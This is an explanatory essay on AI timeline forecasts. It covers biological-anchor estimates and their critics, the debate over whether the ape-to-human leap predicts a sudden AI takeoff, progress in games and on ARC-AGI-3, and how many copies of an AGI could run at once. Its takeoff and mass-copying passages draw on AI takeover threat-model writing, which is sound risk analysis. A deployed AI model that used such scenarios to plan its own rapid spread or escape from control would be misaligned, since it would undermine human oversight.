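Cotra was fairly close on spending and on the price of computing, but she didn't account for developers lengthening their training runs. Her largest mistake was about algorithms, which account for roughly three-quarters of the gap, in orders of magnitude, between her forecast and the measured growth. Effective computing would take 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at her rate, and 12 years at the measured rate.

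Cotra relied mainly on a study of programs that recognise images. It found that the computing needed to match one well-known program, AlexNet, halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra suspected that progress on such a narrow, well-defined task would be unusually fast, so she lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, which reduced the rate of improvement from 1.7x a year to about 1.3x. But Alexander cites later research which found that algorithms improve more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, than at the frontier. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the other three main parts of her model.

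Some readers noticed the weakness early. In 2022, Hobbhahn predicted faster progress in algorithms and objected that Cotra's forecast was too confident because it used single values for uncertain quantities. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that such an elaborate model depended so heavily on one or two guesses.

Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Using Epoch AI's growth rates in Davidson's model, Crox got 2030. Alexander therefore considers Cotra's date about twenty years too late, though he is comparing it with what people around him now expect, not with the actual arrival of AGI. LEAP's median expert still gives 2050 if AGI arrives this century. That is close to Cotra's original date, although LEAP's definition of AGI differs from transformative AI. Cotra's growth rates were wrong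 regardless of which date proves closer.

### Yudkowsky's case against biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, rejected Cotra's whole approach in a 2021 essay. He argued that the amount of computing nature used isn't useful for estimating how much a completely different method will need. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make calculations based on 2020 algorithms irrelevant, so he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

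Alexander illustrated the complaint with a Victorian scientist who forecasts the first spaceship by plotting the size of ships and predicting when one will be as big as the moon. The trend is real and easy to measure, but spaceships depended on rockets. Carl Shulman, replying to Yudkowsky, defended the opposing view that researchers usually find good algorithms soon after they have enough computing to run them. If he is right, the growth of computing still determines when new methods arrive.

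So far, the trends have mostly held. Alexander finds no new method since 2020 on the scale Yudkowsky had in mind, and thinks timelines have shortened because the existing approach improved faster than Cotra assumed. He also credits Yudkowsky with the more general point that AI would arrive early either because current methods worked quickly or because people found better ones.

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), argues that this is too lenient toward Cotra. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times as much training computing as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the last. Much recent progress came from letting models compute for longer before they answer, which Cotra's model did not include. Alexander regards this as a small correction on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.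 One commenter on the reply added that long computations soon cost more than hiring a person.

The reply also objects that nematodes dominate the total, though how much computing individual worms do has no obvious connection with how humans evolved. It argues that this should have warned Cotra that the calculation was meaningless. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving a plausible one in the middle, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. The reply compares this to an economist whose growth forecast allows for both the Second Coming and an alien landing. Even if the two cancelled out, a prime minister who read the forecast would begin to doubt the rest of it.

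This is a fair criticism of using the evolution anchor as a best guess, and of treating agreement between the anchors as evidence. It matters less if the anchor serves only as a generous upper limit, as long as people remember that most of the estimate is computation in worms' nervous systems. Nobody can yet check whether the middle anchor is right, because that would require an AGI and a record of the computing used to train it.

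### The distance to $10^{41}$ FLOP from 2025

With newer inputs, anyone can redo the sum for the evolution anchor. What follows is arithmetic and not a forecast. As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for training a single model was about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP:

$$\log_{10}\frac{10^{41}}{5\times10^{26}}\approx14.3\text{ orders of magnitude}$$

| Growth a year | Years needed | Date reached |
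|---|---|---|
| Computing 3.6x | 26 | 2051 |
| Computing 5x | 20 | 2046 |
| Computing 3.6x, algorithms 3x | 14 | 2039 |
| Computing 5x, algorithms 3x | 12 | 2037 |

Alexander's comparison uses the 3.6x rate, while the 5x rate assumes that the largest training runs grow somewhat faster. Cotra's anchors are based on 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improved 3x a year, progress between 2020 and 2025 had already covered about 2.4 of the 14.3 orders of magnitude. Counting this progress would make the last two dates about two years earlier. Adding Erdil's full correction for luck would delay the dates by five to eleven years.

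None of these growth rates can last that long on anything like today's hardware. In the fastest case, better algorithms cut the computing needed by nearly six orders of magnitude, but the final run still takes about $1.6\times10^{35}$ FLOP. Finishing it in a year would take five trillion chips of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. At a kilowatt each, they would use about 1,400 times as much electricity as the world now generates. Without better algorithms, the run would need about 18,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Chips will become more efficient, but their efficiency would have to improve more than a thousandfold by 2037 for the world's present electricity supply to be enough, even in the fastest case.

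### Why an upper limit says little about the earliest date

If $10^{41}$ FLOP would certainly be enough for AGI, a lack of computing can't hold developers back once they can afford that much, but they could have enough at any point before then. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended Cotra's method as a way to set limits, while agreeing with most of the criticisms he had heard of its details.

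Existing models suggest that the upper limit is very loose. GPT-4's training took about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, which is as much computation as Cotra's worms perform in two seconds. The largest training run in Epoch AI's estimates as of September 2025 used about as much as the worms do in 50 seconds. If training were only as efficient as natural selection, these models should hardly be able to do anything, but they can write software and solve difficult math problems.

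The human lifetime anchor, the lowest of the anchors, seems to have been too low. Adjusted for five years of better algorithms, the same run was equivalent to about $10^{29}$ FLOP in 2020. That is a hundred times the anchor's median, and the run did not produce AGI by most of the definitions in use. About twelve orders of magnitude remain between that run and the evolution anchor. Growth of 10.7x a year would cover them in about twelve years, and the evolution anchor gives no reason to expect AGI at any particular point in that range.

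### Learning from human text

Much of the disagreement between the lifetime and evolution anchors is about how much intelligence people are born with. The lifetime anchor is nearer the truth if a baby's brain is close to a blank network with a good learning rule, and the evolution anchor is nearer if the brain already contains most of what matters at birth. The genome limits how much can be inborn, because it holds only about 750 million bytes, much less than it would take to list the connections between a brain's neurons one by one. Most of that detail must come from growth and learning, although even a short set of instructions can still take evolution a lot of computation to find.

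Language models start with random parameters and no evolved instincts, but they learn from text that already contains the results of human perception, reasoning and argument. Evolution had already produced the brains that wrote this text, so developers don't have to repeat evolution's computation. They also avoid most of the computation that worried Sempere, because training on text doesn't require a simulated world.

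Text also gives much richer feedback than survival does. Training corrects a language model at every word, whereas an animal's whole life provides natural selection with little more than a count of its surviving young.

The models still need far more examples than a person does. Developers now train large models on more than ten trillion words or parts of words, and someone who heard 30,000 words a day would need about 900,000 years to hear that many. Part of this extra text may make up for what evolution gives a child at birth. Developers can supply so much text because it already exists. Physical skills have no comparable record, so for robots the computing needed to simulate a world matters again.

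## The step from ape to human, and whether AI could take a similar step quickly

Cotra's evolution anchor counts the computation of about 600 million years of animal brains, but no animal could do science until the very end of that time. The human and chimpanzee lines split six or seven million years ago, in roughly the last 1%. Humans have since walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites, though the human brain is only around three times as large, with about 86 billion neurons to the chimpanzee's 28 billion.

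If AI develops in a similar way, systems could stay mediocre for a long time and then overtake people quickly. How likely that is depends on why the last step in evolution was so short.

### Yudkowsky's inference from a short step

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on their shared blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. They disagreed mainly about how likely it was that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and Yudkowsky above 10%.

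Yudkowsky argued that a few million years is too short for natural selection to redesign a brain. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material, by his figure, so a fairly small set of changes to an ape's brain must have been enough to produce humans. Humans could master nuclear physics, although none of their ancestors had needed to. If small changes can have such large effects in brains, they might in AI too, and a developer could come across such changes.

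Yudkowsky suggested that the changes came in a cascade. Apes that were good at predicting each other might have become better at understanding themselves, which helped with language, which led to politics, which favoured individuals who could outwit others. He said this particular sequence was a guess. In such a cascade, selection could have worked at a constant pace and still produced a burst of progress.

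His example of a sudden effect from a gradual change was the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. If each split causes $k$ more on average, and $k$ is below 1, a single split leads to a limited total:

$$1+k+k^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-k}$$

The total is 10 when $k$ is 0.9 and 100 when $k$ is 0.99, and the reaction sustains itself when $k$ reaches 1. Enrico Fermi calculated that his pile of uranium and graphite would reach this point between the 56th and 57th layers. The 57th layer was much like the others, but adding it made the pile able to sustain a reaction.

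In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky looked for evidence of such returns in the evolution of the human brain. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If further thinking had little value, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that saved the energy. But brains in the human line grew, so better designs must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

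Yudkowsky also noted that human brains have only about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, which would be hard to explain if each gain in intelligence always needed exponentially more hardware. He accepted that the fossil record does not show how large the returns were. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so there was probably no strong selection for larger brains in recent times.

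AI's progress so far has come with a much larger increase in scale. The largest training runs grew about 5,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, while the brain grew three- or fourfold over millions of years. Better algorithms have also contributed a lot, but developers have not yet found a way to make a leap like the one from ape to human with only a little more hardware.

### Culture as the alternative explanation

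Hanson thought humans pulled ahead by accumulating what they learned. In a 2011 summary of the debate, he argued that language let them copy each other more precisely, while free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for what they copied. In his view, culture brings only small benefits until it has enough support, so a modest improvement could have pushed humans past a threshold without any great advance in brain design.

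The other apes could not catch up, because a useful gene does not pass from one species to another. The spread of farming was less one-sided. According to estimates Hanson cites, invading farmers accounted for only about 20% to 50% of the later population in places such as Europe, and the rest descended from locals, who learned to farm. Hanson expected AI to be more like farming, since developers can learn from each other's work.

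Hanson also expected AI's broad abilities to come mainly from large amounts of knowledge and computing power. The language models of the 2020s partly support this view, because developers improved them largely by training similar kinds of network on much more text, with much more computing power. But he had admired Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge that people entered by hand, and today's models did not come from that approach.

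Yudkowsky replied in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that individual intelligence and culture depend on each other. He thought chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years, even if they could transfer skills directly between their brains. He conceded that the more of human success people attribute to culture, the less they can attribute to better brains. If culture was a threshold that can be crossed only once, AI would not get the same gain. However, humans still cannot pass on a complete skill the way a computer copies a file, so they may have only just crossed that threshold.

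*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and writing about 5,300, so the species had no writing for 98% of its history. Brains have changed little since writing began, so culture must account for nearly all of the progress from clay tablets to spacecraft. This doesn't show that an ape could have made the same progress, because changes to the brain made cumulative culture possible. The dispute is about how large those changes were and whether AI developers still have something similar to find.

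### Christiano on what evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the step was abrupt but thought it was a poor guide to AI. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) quotes the argument at length from Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*:

1. Natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and bred, whether or not they could invent things or teach.
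2. Much of the benefit of culture goes to the group and to later generations, while selection acts mostly on individuals and cannot look ahead.
3. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at culture could therefore have remained unused for millions of years.
4. Once circumstances made those changes pay off for individuals, they could spread quickly.
5. AI developers try to make their systems useful all the time, so they should pick up such changes as they go.

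Christiano therefore expected a "slow takeoff", in which very powerful AI transforms the world before incredibly powerful AI exists. His test was that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would be far faster than ordinary economic growth.

Ngo doubted both halves of the argument. Other species may lack culture because it would be little use to them, rather than because selection overlooked it. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $p$, the skill passes along a chain with an average length of about $1/(1-p)$, the same formula as for Fermi's neutrons. Raising $p$ from 90% to 95% doubles the length from 10 to 20. If brains had to become fairly good before culture was worth having, some of the jump would have occurred whatever evolution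 selected for. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* pointed out that catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow gradually.

Developers can also overlook simple ideas. Ngo's example was neural networks, which much of the field dismissed for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book in 1969. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change. He called both numbers very rough.

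Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended Christiano in the comments. He compared evolution to a physics student who later takes up abstract algebra and improves unusually fast, but only because the student had been working on something else. Similarly, evolution had not been selecting for culture, whereas AI developers do select for intelligence. Shah would expect fairly continuous progress even if developers were no better at searching than evolution, because they would be measuring the right thing.

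When Yudkowsky and Christiano returned to the subject in 2021, Yudkowsky objected that different selection pressures do not by themselves make smooth progress likely. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the impact on the environment. He also mentioned AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which far exceeded the previous trend in playing strength with little new technology.

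Since then, companies have released a long series of AI systems, most of them somewhat more useful than the last. That fits Christiano's picture better than one in which AI has little effect until it crosses a threshold. But the world economy has not come close to doubling in four years. And a threshold could still lie ahead despite the gradual progress so far, just as Fermi's pile behaved predictably for 56 layers before going critical.

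### Pope on learning that dies with the learner

The most detailed argument against using the ape-human step comes from Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Quintin Pope is an AI researcher, and a "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly begin to extend to many new areas. He explains the human version as follows:

1. Evolution works on two levels. Selection changes the genes slightly in each generation, and each animal also learns during its life.
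2. Learning is much faster than selection. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion updates for each change that selection makes.
3. In most species, nearly all of this learning disappears when the animal dies, and the next generation starts again.
4. Human culture preserved some of it. If only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than the genes.
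5. The sudden gain came from ending an enormous waste, and not from a sudden improvement in how each brain learned.

The figure of 100,000 is only illustrative, because an update in one brain is hard to compare with a change in a population's genes. A person who remembers where they left a spear, for example, has not added to human knowledge. Still, the figure would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude to undermine the main point.

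AI developers avoid this waste by putting most of a training budget into one large model, whose parameters retain what it learns at every step. Copying evolution would mean training millions of small models for a billion steps each, keeping a trace of what made some of them better learners, and deleting the rest. AI training data also contain knowledge that people have already passed down, so in Pope's view AI already benefits from cultural transmission.

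New models usually do start from scratch, which looks like the same waste. But each generation tends to use much more computing than the last. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier ones together would amount to only 11% of the newest:

$$0.1+0.01+0.001+\dots\approx0.11$$

Recovering all that earlier work would help somewhat, but far less than culture did. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, for example if AI speeds up AI research, but he would look for evidence of that in AI development.

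Pope concludes that forecasters should stop citing evolution altogether if people understand what caused the human jump and that cause is absent from AI. He compares it to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, which is not evidence about other cars. Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), calls the conclusion "quite a leap". Few historical comparisons in any subject would meet such a strict standard. A reply to Mowshowitz defends the car example, which was meant to show two cases that look alike but have entirely different causes.

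A more serious problem is that nobody is sure why the jump from ape to human happened. Other animals already had ways to pass on what they learned. Young chimpanzees watch their mothers use tools, and in two regions of the monkey brain about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. If passing on knowledge was so valuable, it is odd that apes gained so little from it when they could already imitate. Perhaps they lacked something else, such as symbols, fire or a new way of cooperating. AI could similarly have plenty of capacity to share knowledge but lack a particular idea that would make much better use of it.

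Imitation does convey much less than speech. A young ape can copy what its mother does but cannot ask why, so improvements rarely build up. Pope's explanation may therefore be mostly right, but his advice to ignore evolution requires more confidence in the whole mechanism than the evidence justifies.

AI also still loses some of what it learns. A user can teach a language model a new method in one conversation, but the model won't know it in the next. Developers partly reduce this loss by letting systems keep notes and by training later models on records of earlier use. In the debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson asked whether anything people now continually lose could one day accumulate, as knowledge did in humans. What AI learns in separate conversations is an obvious candidate.

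### Pretraining as evolution or as a lifetime

How much AI could gain by keeping those lessons depends partly on which stage of its training corresponds to evolution. In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Andrej Karpathy and Richard Sutton compared pretraining with nature in different ways in separate 2025 interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

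Karpathy called pretraining a "crappy evolution". A zebra can run within an hour or so of birth, so it must be born with most of that ability. Developers cannot rerun evolution to give a model a similar start, but they can train it to imitate text, which gives it a usable starting point for other kinds of training.

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), thought imitation was the wrong place to start. An animal learns by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting, while a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. On this view, pretraining doesn't closely resemble evolution or the learning an animal does in its lifetime.

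The size of the genome is a problem for Karpathy's comparison. The genome holds about 750 million bytes, and natural selection seems to preserve only around 8% of them, or 60 million, for building the whole body. Recording each of the brain's $10^{14}$ or more connections in one byte would take more than 100,000 times as much space as the whole genome. A language model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about 2,700 times as much space as the genome. Evolution seems to have supplied compact instructions for building a brain that learns well, while pretraining also gives a model facts. Karpathy acknowledged this difference, saying that pretraining provides both knowledge and general problem-solving skill, and he suspected that models rely too much on the knowledge.

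The genome also gives some support to Yudkowsky. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 35 million single letters, and roughly half of those changes happened in the human line. Each takes about four bytes to record, or around 70 million bytes in total, and most of the changes probably have no effect. Insertions and duplications would add to the total, but the list of changes that turned an ape into a human is still short. A short list could still be hard to find. As the hard-steps model showed, a single step can be extremely unlikely and still appear quick on the planets where it succeeds.

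If pretraining plays the part of evolution, each conversation is like a short life whose lessons disappear at the end. This is much closer to the two-level process that Pope said AI lacks. But in Pope's account, brains made about a billion updates for every step of selection, while no developer uses anything like a billion times as much computing on inference as on training. A method that let models keep what they learn could still be an important advance, but the comparison with culture gives no reason to expect a 100,000-fold gain.

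### How long AI took to cross the human range in chess and Go

In some games, machines have gone from playing like a beginner to beating the best human. If a small change in design separates apes from humans, the differences between humans should be smaller still. We might then expect an AI that can match a weak player to overtake the champion soon afterwards.

| Milestone | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
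| Program can beat a beginner | Late 1950s | About 1970 |
| Program beats a strong professional on equal terms | 1988 (Bent Larsen) | 2015 (Fan Hui) |
| Program beats one of the very best players in a match | 1997 (Garry Kasparov) | 2016 (Lee Sedol) |
| Time from first milestone to last | About 40 years | About 46 years |

In both chess and Go, the full crossing took decades. The last part took nine years in chess but only about five months in Go, where AlphaGo went from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee Sedol. Chess fits Christiano's expectation of gradual progress quite well, while the end of the Go record looks more like the jumps Yudkowsky had in mind.

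How long such a step takes also depends on whether one counts the work of the whole field or the training of a single system. In 2017, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero from random play, without human games. After 36 hours, it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, but researchers had spent nearly half a century finding a method that could learn so quickly.

The most striking feature of the step from ape to human was the range of things people became able to do. Neither game tests that range, and AlphaGo could not play chess or design a reactor.

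### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

A test called ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring general learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, puts an AI system into unfamiliar computer games without instructions. The system has to work out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The score also depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people, so a score of 50% does not necessarily mean that it finished half the games.

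The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the best of the leading models scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and in September the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores are the fairest to compare because they all used the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

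This looks like a sudden leap, but part of the impression comes from the percentage scale, which compresses differences near 0% and 100%. One way to allow for that is to divide each score by its distance from 100%:

| Date | Score | Score ÷ (100 − score) | Growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 0.50% | 0.005 | |
| July 2026 | 30.16% | 0.43 | 86-fold in about four months |
| September 2026 | 62.7% | 1.68 | 3.9-fold in about six weeks |

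On this scale, the results improved very fast but steadily, by roughly threefold a month in both periods. Three results from two companies are too few to establish a trend, but they can be explained without a single threshold like the one Fermi's pile crossed.

The cause of the rise is also unclear. Developers knew about the test from March and could have trained their models on similar games. The harness, the software that runs the model, also makes a large difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness, and on the same day the same model scored 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

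The foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are short, have definite goals and respond immediately, while plenty of office work has none of these features. A high score shows that a system can quickly learn an unfamiliar task within a single session. Chimpanzees can also do this to some extent, and it is not what most clearly sets humans apart from them. Measuring that difference would take a test with many rounds in which each system builds on what earlier ones discovered, which ARC-AGI-3 does not include.

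## How fast a trained AGI could be copied, compared with the spread of a gene

Each genetic change that separated humans from other apes began in one individual and could spread only through that individual's descendants. By contrast, a developer can load a trained AGI onto every suitable computer it has. The number of copies depends on how many chips the developer has and how much computing each copy needs. Estimates range from under a hundred thousand to billions.

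### How long a useful gene takes to spread

Suppose each copy of a new gene variant raises its carrier's expected number of surviving children by a fraction $s$. People carry two copies of most genes, so a population of $N$ people has $2N$ copies, and the variant starts as one of them. Its share of the total, $p$, changes with each generation $t$ at a rate of about

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=s\,p\,(1-p)$$

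Growth is slow at the start because few people carry the variant, and slow at the end because few people lack it. Going from a single copy to all but one takes

$$t\approx\frac{2\ln(2N)}{s}\text{ generations}$$

Geneticists often put the effective size of the early human population at about 10,000. With that number and an advantage of 1%, the formula gives $2\times9.9/0.01$, or about 2,000 generations, which is 50,000 years at 25 years per generation. The variant spends more than half of this time below 1% or above 99% of the population.

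Population size has little effect. Spreading through a billion people would take about 4,300 generations, only a little over twice as many as spreading through 10,000. The size of the advantage matters much more, since a variant with a 5% advantage would spread through the smaller population in about 10,000 years. The variant that lets many European adults digest milk seems to have spread about that fast, and its advantage is often estimated at several percent.

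Most useful variants never spread. About 98% of those with a 1% advantage disappear by chance while only a few people carry them, so the same mutation would have to occur about 50 times, on average, before it spread. Bacteria can spread genes faster by passing small rings of DNA directly to their neighbours, including those of other species, which is one reason antibiotic resistance spreads so quickly.

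### Copying a model

A trillion-parameter model is a file of about two trillion bytes. A connection of 100 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data centre, can copy it in under three minutes. If every machine that has the file sends it to another, the number of copies doubles each round, and more than 100,000 machines have it after 17 rounds, or about 45 minutes. The gene in the example took roughly 600 million times as long to spread.

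This ratio exaggerates AI's advantage, because a copied file is useless without a chip to run it. The gene's 50,000 years include the birth and upbringing of every carrier, but the 45 minutes leave out the years it takes to build chip factories, data centres and power stations. The comparison is fairer if the machines already exist and are running an older model, since the developer can replace that model on all of them in a day.

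As a gene variant spreads, each carrier is also a new test of whether it helps. A company can put a model on every machine before anyone notices a serious fault, and every copy will have that fault. Irish farmers had a similar problem in the 1840s, when they grew mostly one variety of potato from genetically identical cuttings and a single disease destroyed the crop across the country.

### Karnofsky's 300 million copies

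Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned Cotra's report on biological anchors, used its figures in 2022 to estimate how many copies a developer could run. The calculation in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* concerns a system that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Karnofsky assumed that training it takes $10^{30}$ FLOP and that running it at human level takes $10^{14}$ FLOP/s:

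$$\frac{10^{30}\text{ FLOP}}{10^{14}\text{ FLOP/s}}=10^{16}\text{ seconds}\approx 300\text{ million years}$$

With as much computing as the training took, the developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is around 6% of the world's working-age population, and over 1,000 times the number of people Intel or Google employed. Karnofsky considered this number only a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to use existing chips more efficiently.

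The number of copies that can run at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the chips used for it can run 300 million copies. If the same training took 100 days, the chips' combined speed must be more than three times as high, so they could run over a billion.

Karnofsky guessed that the system would arrive around 2036, on the early side of Cotra's range, and that running it would take a tenth of the computing power in her central estimate. Using her central estimate of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s instead would give about 30 million copies.

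The calculation also makes a less obvious assumption about how much experience the system needs to learn its job. Cotra's training figure is the model's FLOP per second times its seconds of experience, so dividing by FLOP per second leaves only the experience. The result, 300 million copies running for a year, therefore restates the assumption that the system needs 300 million years of experience. If a system learned as efficiently as a child, its developer could run far fewer copies on the first day, because training would have required fewer chips.

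### Estimates from existing chips

Karnofsky was counting copies of a future system on future chips. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* instead starts from the chips OpenAI had in 2025 and the work GPT-5 could already do. It counts tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes:

1. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) for running its models, enough for about $10^{25}$ FLOP a day.
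2. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which would allow roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Counting ChatGPT messages gives about 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two methods and settled on 19 trillion.
3. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If GPT-5's tokens were worth as much as human ones, OpenAI would have about 80 million digital workers.
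4. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 uses 100,000 to a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. That brings the number down to between 2.4 and 24 million.

Combining the last two steps gives a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers are equivalent to people only on tasks that GPT-5 can do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees with them.

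A method closer to Karnofsky's gives far fewer workers. If each worker needs as much computing as a brain, at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, the same chips can run only about 100,000. (Epoch AI calls this about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70.) At Karnofsky's $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, they could run about 1.2 million. So the count for one company's chips in one year ranges from 100,000 to 80 million, depending on the method used to convert computing into workers.

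Epoch AI's token counts can also be used to redo Karnofsky's calculation for a language model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, and running the model takes two. The computing used to train on ten trillion tokens could therefore generate 30 trillion. A person who thinks 240,000 tokens a day for 250 days a year thinks 60 million tokens a year, so the same computing would supply 500,000 workers for a year. At GPT-5's rates on METR's tasks, it would supply only 15,000 to 150,000 workers.

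This is hundreds of times smaller than Karnofsky's number, mainly because his system needs much more experience. But by Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's chips generate 30 trillion tokens in less than two days. A developer with that many customers already owns many chips for running models, and the number of those chips determines how many copies of a new model it can deploy at first.

*Counting AGIs* quotes a forecast for the next few years from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected enough chips for perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AGI exists. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario from the AI Futures Project, predicts that a leading company at the end of 2027 will run about a million superintelligent copies on 6% of its computing power. Each would think at 50 times human speed, so together they would produce as much thought as 50 million people.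 They would be better suited than 50 million people to a long chain of reasoning, where each step has to wait for the one before.

The newest estimate is based on memory instead of FLOP. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, has to keep its earlier steps in the chip's fast memory, which can run out before computing power does. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they are based on leading models, or billions if they are based on efficient open models, which anyone can download.

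| Source | Computing counted | Human-level workers or agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | One future training run, reused over a year | About 300 million |
| Epoch AI, using the brain's FLOP/s | OpenAI's chips for running models in 2025 | About 100,000 |
| Epoch AI, using tokens | The same chips | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| AI 2027 | 6% of one company's computing at the end of 2027 | 1 million at 50 times human speed |
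| Epoch AI, using memory | Memory shipped worldwide through 2027 | 33 to 171 million agents |

The last row counts agents across every company in the world, whether or not they can do a whole job. If the first AGI appeared in 2027, its developer would control only part of that memory. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that much of the world's AI computing was outside the leading laboratories, although OpenAI's supply was growing about fourfold a year.

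### What each copy costs to run

All these estimates depend on how much computing a copy uses for each task. Recent models reason at length before they answer, and the philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could reduce the impact of the first human-level models. If the first AGI needs 100 times as much computing per task to reach human level, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies.

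According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10, while the engineer costs $50 to $100. The lower rows of the table apply Ord's argument to those figures, on the assumption that prices rise in step with computing.

| Computing per task, relative to GPT-5 | Workers on OpenAI's 2025 chips | Price of an hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 7 million | $1 to $10 |
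| 10x | 700,000 | $10 to $100 |
| 100x | 70,000 | $100 to $1,000 |

In the last row, the AI costs at least as much as the engineer. LEAP's definition of AGI allows a price of up to five times the human wage, so the AI might still qualify, but most employers would have no reason to buy it. Its developer might use it only for work where speed or secrecy is worth the money.

GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also predicts fewer and more expensive copies, but only when the extra computing is used to serve requests. Developers can also let a model think for a long time during training and then train it on the results. The finished model may then give good answers quickly, so each copy may not be expensive to run even if the model was expensive to develop.

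Other researchers doubt that the burden will last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies to Ord that the price of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found rapid declines in the price of reaching a given benchmark score in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The worldwide supply of chips also tripled in 2025. At that rate, it would make up for a hundredfold increase in computing per task in just over four years, even if prices didn't fall. Ord could accept all this, since his argument is about the period just after the first AGI appears, and four years is a long delay for a forecast of sudden deployment.

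Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that models use more computing partly because they now take on bigger jobs. A task that takes a person a week should need more computing than one that takes an hour. The number of copies would fall in the way Ord describes only if replacing each hour of human work took more computing than before.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth a day. At Epoch AI's price for GPT-5, $2,400 would buy work that would take a person at least 240 hours. The median researcher probably did not get that much finished work every day, because the agents succeeded on only 46% of tasks that would take a person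 two to four hours. Failed attempts, harder tasks and more expensive models could all explain the difference, and an estimate based on the price of successful work can easily miss them.

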